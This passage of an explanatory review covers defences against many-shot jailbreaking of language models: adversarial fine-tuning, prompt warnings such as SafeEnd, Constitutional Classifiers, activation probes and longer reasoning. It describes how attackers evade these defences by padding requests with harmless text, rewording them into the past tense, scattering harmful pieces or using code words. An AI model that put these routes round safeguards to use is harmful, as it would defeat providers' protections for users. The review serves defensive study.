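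The researchers also tried training the model on the fake assistant's replies as well as the final one. This weakened the influence of extra examples even more, but they abandoned it as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour. They tried activation steering too, but it either had no effect or disrupted the model's normal use of its prompt.

### Effects on ordinary use

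A model that refuses everything would do well in the table above, so Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the models on 200 harmless requests that sound harmful. The trained model refused fewer of these than the original did, and it was at least as good at refusing 200 harmful requests.

The further-trained model could still learn in context on a simple odd-or-even task, the only one tested. With up to 64 examples, it performed almost identically to the original model.

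The training made the model slightly worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, a standard test of answers to open-ended questions, the trained model scored 7.73 and the original 7.85, a difference that could easily be chance. The decline was clearer when Claude and GPT-4 judged the two models' replies side by side after long, friendly conversations. Claude preferred the original model's reply 52% of the time and the trained model's 23%. GPT-4 preferred the original by 59% to 20%.

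The trained model had become less inclined to explain things and make lists. Judges who saw its replies alone rarely considered them inappropriate. The exception was one varied set of real conversations, where they also marked down the original model. They preferred the trained model's refusals, which were more specific and more polite. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the change in style. They didn't test that, but a developer could add the attack prompts to its normal training data instead of running a separate stage afterwards.

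### Why did the curve flatten this time?

Ackerman and Panickssery also measured how the probability of bad answers changed as the prompt grew. After the training, adding examples no longer made bad answers more likely on three of the four tests. On the fourth, which used harmful requests from the same source as the training data, the effect weakened but didn't disappear. In Anil and colleagues' earlier experiments, adding examples kept making bad answers more likely even after training.

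Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the invented role tags in their training data. They report that a model trained without these tags didn't generalise beyond its training set. The varied tags may have forced the model to recognise the attack by its content rather than by a familiar format.

Attack length may also help explain the different results. The 2024 study trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful answers and tested on 48, so their test attacks were never longer than those used in training. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2024 models didn't become less sensitive to examples even within the range used in training. The two studies also used different models and data, and neither changed one factor at a time.

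A useful experiment would be to train copies of one model on attacks with at most 10, 50 or 250 examples, with and without invented tags, and test them all on attacks with 1,000 examples. That would show whether the protection ends near the length of the longest training prompt.

### When is a delay enough?

Training that only increases the number of fabricated dialogues an attack needs is still enough if that many don't fit in the context window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might therefore be enough for a product with a fixed context window.

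The delay can be large when the exponent is small. With an exponent of 0.1 and K at zero, raising C by 10% multiplies the number of examples needed by 2.6, and raising it by 50% multiplies the number by 58. Claude 2.0's scores on malicious requests fell even more slowly than an exponent of 0.1 would produce. But a second jailbreak that lowered C by 10% would cut the number of examples needed by about two-thirds, which is why Anil and colleagues doubt that a higher intercept is a lasting solution.

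Ackerman and Panickssery's results show how hard it is to tell whether a delay is long enough. They estimated that bad answers to harmful requests from the training source begin when the negative log-likelihood falls to about 1 per token. They projected that the trained model would reach that point at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens, but Meta gives 128,000 for Llama 3.1. That window would hold about 1,000 such examples, so the trained model could fail well within it.

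But the projection depends heavily on the score at which the model starts to fail. With cleaned input, the original model's score had fallen slightly below 1 after 48 examples, yet only 1% of its replies were inappropriate. If the trained model still resisted the attack at that score, the fitted curve implies it would fail only at 5,000 examples or more, far more than the context window can hold. Testing it with a 1,000-example prompt would be more informative than either estimate.

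A developer also has to allow for the shortest examples that work. Suppose training raises the number of examples needed to make the gardening model discuss roses from 200 to 2,000. At 340 tokens each, 2,000 examples would take up 680,000 tokens, so a product with a 200,000-token window would be safe from the plain attack. If 90-token examples worked just as well, 2,000 of them would fit. If the developer later extended the window to a million tokens, the 340-token examples would fit too, even with no change to the model's training.

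## Can warnings, filters or longer reasoning stop it in use?

A provider can defend a model in use without changing its weights by adding safety text to each prompt, running a separate filter over prompts and answers, or letting the model reason for longer before it replies. Safety text at the end of the prompt brought the attack's success rates below 5% in two studies. Filters have worked well against jailbreaks in general on the few subjects they cover, but their developers don't report separate results for many-shot prompts. Longer reasoning defeated the attack on arithmetic problems but made no clear difference on harmful requests.

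### Refusals and warnings on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt. They first tried the In-Context Defense, which Wei and colleagues had proposed in 2023. They collected 20 harmful questions that Claude 2.0 had refused, checked the refusals by hand, and put these exchanges before every incoming prompt. This lowered the success rate of attacks with 205 harmful examples only from 61% to 54%.

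A seven-point drop on 256 questions could be due to chance, but the effect was also small at the other prompt lengths Anil and colleagues tried. The harmful examples outnumbered the refusals ten to one and were closer to the target request. A provider could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

The second change was a two-part warning. A paragraph before the prompt told Claude 2.0 that the question might try to trick it and that it was free to refuse, and a one-sentence reminder followed the target request. With the same 205 examples, the attack's success rate fell to 2%, and it stayed low at every length from eight examples up.

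The test questions came from the deception category according to the paper's main text, but from all the categories of malicious request according to its appendix. The 61% starting rate fits the appendix better, because in the main experiment Claude 2.0 complied with 73% of deceptive requests at this length and averaged 59% across the four categories.

Anil and colleagues first wanted to find out whether any change to the prompt could stop the attack, and they left the side effects for later work. Those could be considerable, because a model told before every question that it can refuse might turn away a crime novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses, even though the warning also says the question may be harmless. The researchers also report no test against an attacker who knew about the warning.

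### Weaker results on Llama

Ma and colleagues tried several defences on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 AdvBench requests, again counting a success if any of three tries worked. Their safety reminder went only into the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. The table gives success rates in per cent, with Llama Guard as the grader:

| Defence | 8 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
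|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 48 | 42 |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 0 | 42 | 44 |
| Refusal first, original wording | 2 | 48 | 46 |
| Refusal first, researchers' own wording | 10 | 52 | 48 |
| Perplexity filter | 2 | 48 | 42 |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 6 | 52 | 52 |
| Small changes to the text | 0 | 38 | 42 |

The test used 50 requests, so each one changes the attack success rate by two percentage points. Ma and colleagues describe the reminder as effective against short attacks, but its success at eight shots depends on a single request. At 64 shots it made a difference of three requests, and at 128 the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one. The small differences between defences mean little, but it is much clearer that none of them brought the rate near zero once the prompt held 64 examples.

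The perplexity filter had no effect. Such a filter measures how improbable a text is and blocks anything that looks like gibberish, so it can catch the computer-optimised strings that some other jailbreaks use. Many-shot examples are fluent prose, so the filter does not block them.

Ma and colleagues write that splitting words into unusual tokens helped at eight shots, but in their results the attack success rate rose from 2% to 6%. Their phrase-matching grader scored 100% of attacks against this defence as successful at every prompt length. The model may have copied the broken-up words into its refusals, so that they no longer matched the grader's list of refusal phrases.

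### Was it the position or the model?

The warning on Claude 2.0 came partly at the end of the prompt, while the reminder on Llama came only at the start. Chen and colleagues tested how much position matters by placing one fixed refusal example in different parts of an attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Without the example, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests. The rate fell to 58% with the example at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end.

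Only the position changed, so this is good evidence that safety text works best at the end of the prompt. Dai and Patel likewise found that harmful examples have more influence when they come last. The 20 refusals at the start did little to protect Claude 2.0, so a larger model doesn't seem to make up for poor placement.

Differences in model and wording could still explain part of the gap. Anil and colleagues didn't test the two halves of their warning separately, and Ma and colleagues didn't try a reminder at the end. The published results don't rule out that the first half alone would have worked on Claude 2.0.

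### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues turned the end position into a defence called SafeEnd. The provider adds the same short exchange after every request, in which a user asks how to get round a system's security checks and the assistant declines. The researchers tested it on two small open models and two commercial ones. The table gives the success rates of the plain many-shot attack in per cent:

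| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

Two methods that fine-tune the model against harmful conversations left the attack's success rate on HarmBench at 25% and 28% for Llama. SafeEnd kept success rates at or below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples.

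Chen and colleagues label the starting rates in the table as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere in the paper they report that Llama reached its highest rate, 63.5%, at 64 examples, and that Qwen rose from 22% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The table may therefore show these two models' highest rates. If so, the defence lowers the rates at 32 examples by less than the table suggests, although the rates with SafeEnd are low either way.

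On Llama, the defence added only about 0.05 seconds to a request with 64 examples, compared with 0.9 seconds for a perplexity filter. The defence also had little effect on ordinary work. Llama's score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On a second set of harmless questions, Qwen's refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

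These results are a little surprising, because the added exchange is complete in itself and comes after the user's question. Chen and colleagues don't explain what makes the model return to the earlier question and answer it. They theorize that the refusal undoes the effect of the harmful examples on the request, but this can't be literally right for models such as Llama. These models process text from left to right, so later text can change the answer but not how the model has already represented the request.

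The bigger gap is that Chen and colleagues report no attack designed to get around SafeEnd. They tested three other jailbreaks besides the plain many-shot attack, but leave "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. The added exchange never changes and is printed in the paper, so a real attacker could easily know it. Anyone running an open model can leave the exchange out.

### Filters outside the model

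A separate filter that reads only the model's answer has an advantage over text in the prompt, because the attacker's examples never reach it. For instance, 200 exchanges about compost might get the gardening model to discuss roses, but they would not affect a filter that reads only the reply about roses.

Anthropic uses this idea in its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The system has two filters, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the prompt before the guarded model answers. The other reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Anthropic begins with a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, has a helpful-only model write examples of both, and trains the filters on them. The training data also includes automatically generated jailbreaks, some of them long.

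Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output filter mitigates, but their evidence is indirect. They invited outsiders to break an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

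None of the successful partial attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. Most either reworded a question until it looked innocent or drew out very long answers that scored points with the grader. The participants knew how the system worked, which makes this a tougher test than SafeEnd has faced. But many-shot jailbreaking may be missing because it failed or because few people tried it. Sharma and colleagues mention that participants used few-shot attacks but give no numbers for long prompts.

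The early version was too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later one, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of the automated jailbreak attempts in a test, compared with 14% for the model alone. Those attempts drew on published techniques, including the 2024 many-shot paper, but the 95% covers all the techniques together, not many-shot jailbreaking alone.

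### Newer filters and long prompts

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two ways attackers had got past the earlier system. Some scattered pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, so the input filter didn't recognise it. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words, which the output filter couldn't interpret because it couldn't see the question.

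The new system therefore evaluates the answer together with the prompt. To save money, it first screens every exchange with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the guarded model's activations as input. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter. When Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

Outsiders spent about 1,700 hours attacking this version. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found general jailbreaks for an intermediate version using automated tools and a lot of effort.

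The redesign could both help and hinder the defence against many-shot prompts. A filter that sees the prompt can recognise hundreds of harmful exchanges, but it is now exposed to them too. The probe has a similar problem, because it reads the activations of a model that has just processed the attack. It is not known whether the drift in activations that Chen and colleagues saw in two small models would mislead a probe trained on jailbreaks.

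The published tests don't settle this question. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and larger filters, they limited the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest 2024 prompts.

The filters also cover only a few subjects. Most of the requests in He and Li's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, so even a perfect filter for those weapons could barely change the high success rate they found.

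### What a filter can miss

A plain many-shot prompt should be easy for a prompt filter to catch, since nearly all of it is harmful. A long harmless text with one harmful request at the end is harder to catch, and such texts also weakened refusals on some models. If a filter averaged a harm score over every word, for example, two hundred harmful answers would produce a high average, but a ten-word harmful request after 50,000 harmless words would barely raise it.

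In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google trained filters called probes, which use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Designs that averaged over the whole text lost the signal from a short harmful passage, while another common design raised too many false alarms. Training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times the resources for similar results.

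Kramár and colleagues did better with a probe that takes the highest score from any part of the text, so harmless padding can't lower the score. They also passed uncertain cases to a full language model, and one combination made fewer mistakes than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has used the findings to put probes into Gemini. But the researchers concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

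Some filters never process the end of a long prompt. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a filter designed for inputs of up to 256 tokens. In a test that placed a passage before a question and its answer, this limit cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. With the same limit, the filter would process less than one average example of a many-shot prompt and none of the target request. *LongGuard* (2026) cites many-shot jailbreaking as one reason to study filters on long inputs, and it proposes changes that restored detection on five benchmarks without retraining.

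Filters face other difficulties besides prompt length. A filter for dangerous instructions wouldn't flag a model that insults someone who asks about guitars, or that answers yes to a psychopathic statement. A filter that checks the prompt for harmful examples could block a moderator's batch of abusive comments submitted for labeling. An output filter would be less likely to block this task, because a list of labels contains nothing harmful.

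### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can adjust how much computing power they use for this. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI hadn't trained either model to resist many-shot attacks.

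In the main test, the attacker tried to make the model answer a mathematics problem incorrectly. Each prompt contained an instruction to ignore any text between two markers, followed by a problem such as 66 times 53. Between the markers, the attacker placed many similar problems, all with the answer 42. In other versions, the examples gave the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

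Longer attacks succeeded more often, as in the 2024 experiments. But for attacks of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In one published chain of reasoning, the model identified the run of 42s, cited the instruction to ignore the marked text, and worked out the correct answer, 3,498.

When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate first rose as the model reasoned more, then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think it rose at first because a model with very little computing power couldn't carry out the attacker's pattern in full.

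The prompt in this test gave the models a rule to disregard the examples. A real many-shot prompt contains no such rule, so the model has to recognise for itself that the earlier answers were wrong to give and that it should refuse the last request. Zaremba and colleagues chose tasks with clear rules to separate the effect of reasoning from that of vague safety policies.

Their results on harmful requests were less encouraging. The plain attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, so reasoning had little room to help. When the researchers put the requests into the past tense, which other work had found to reduce refusals, the success rate reached 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it.

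They blame this more on the test than on the models. In one case, a model answered a question about how people used to get away with plagiarism with a general overview. The grader counted the answer as harmful, although it contained nothing illegal. If many of the successful attacks were like this, even a model that reasoned perfectly would have given the same answers. In that case, the test doesn't show whether reasoning helps against harmful many-shot requests.

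Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers can also use some prompts to make o1-mini reason less, which makes it easier to mislead, though o1-preview resisted better. A provider could watch for unusually short reasoning. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. The effect reversed when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, and that access is hard to prevent when people run the model themselves.

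*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already fairly robust, and that even light fine-tuning on attacks increases the benefit. Neither result is specific to many-shot prompts. If the second also holds for them, longer reasoning would protect a model more if it had already been trained on many-shot attacks.
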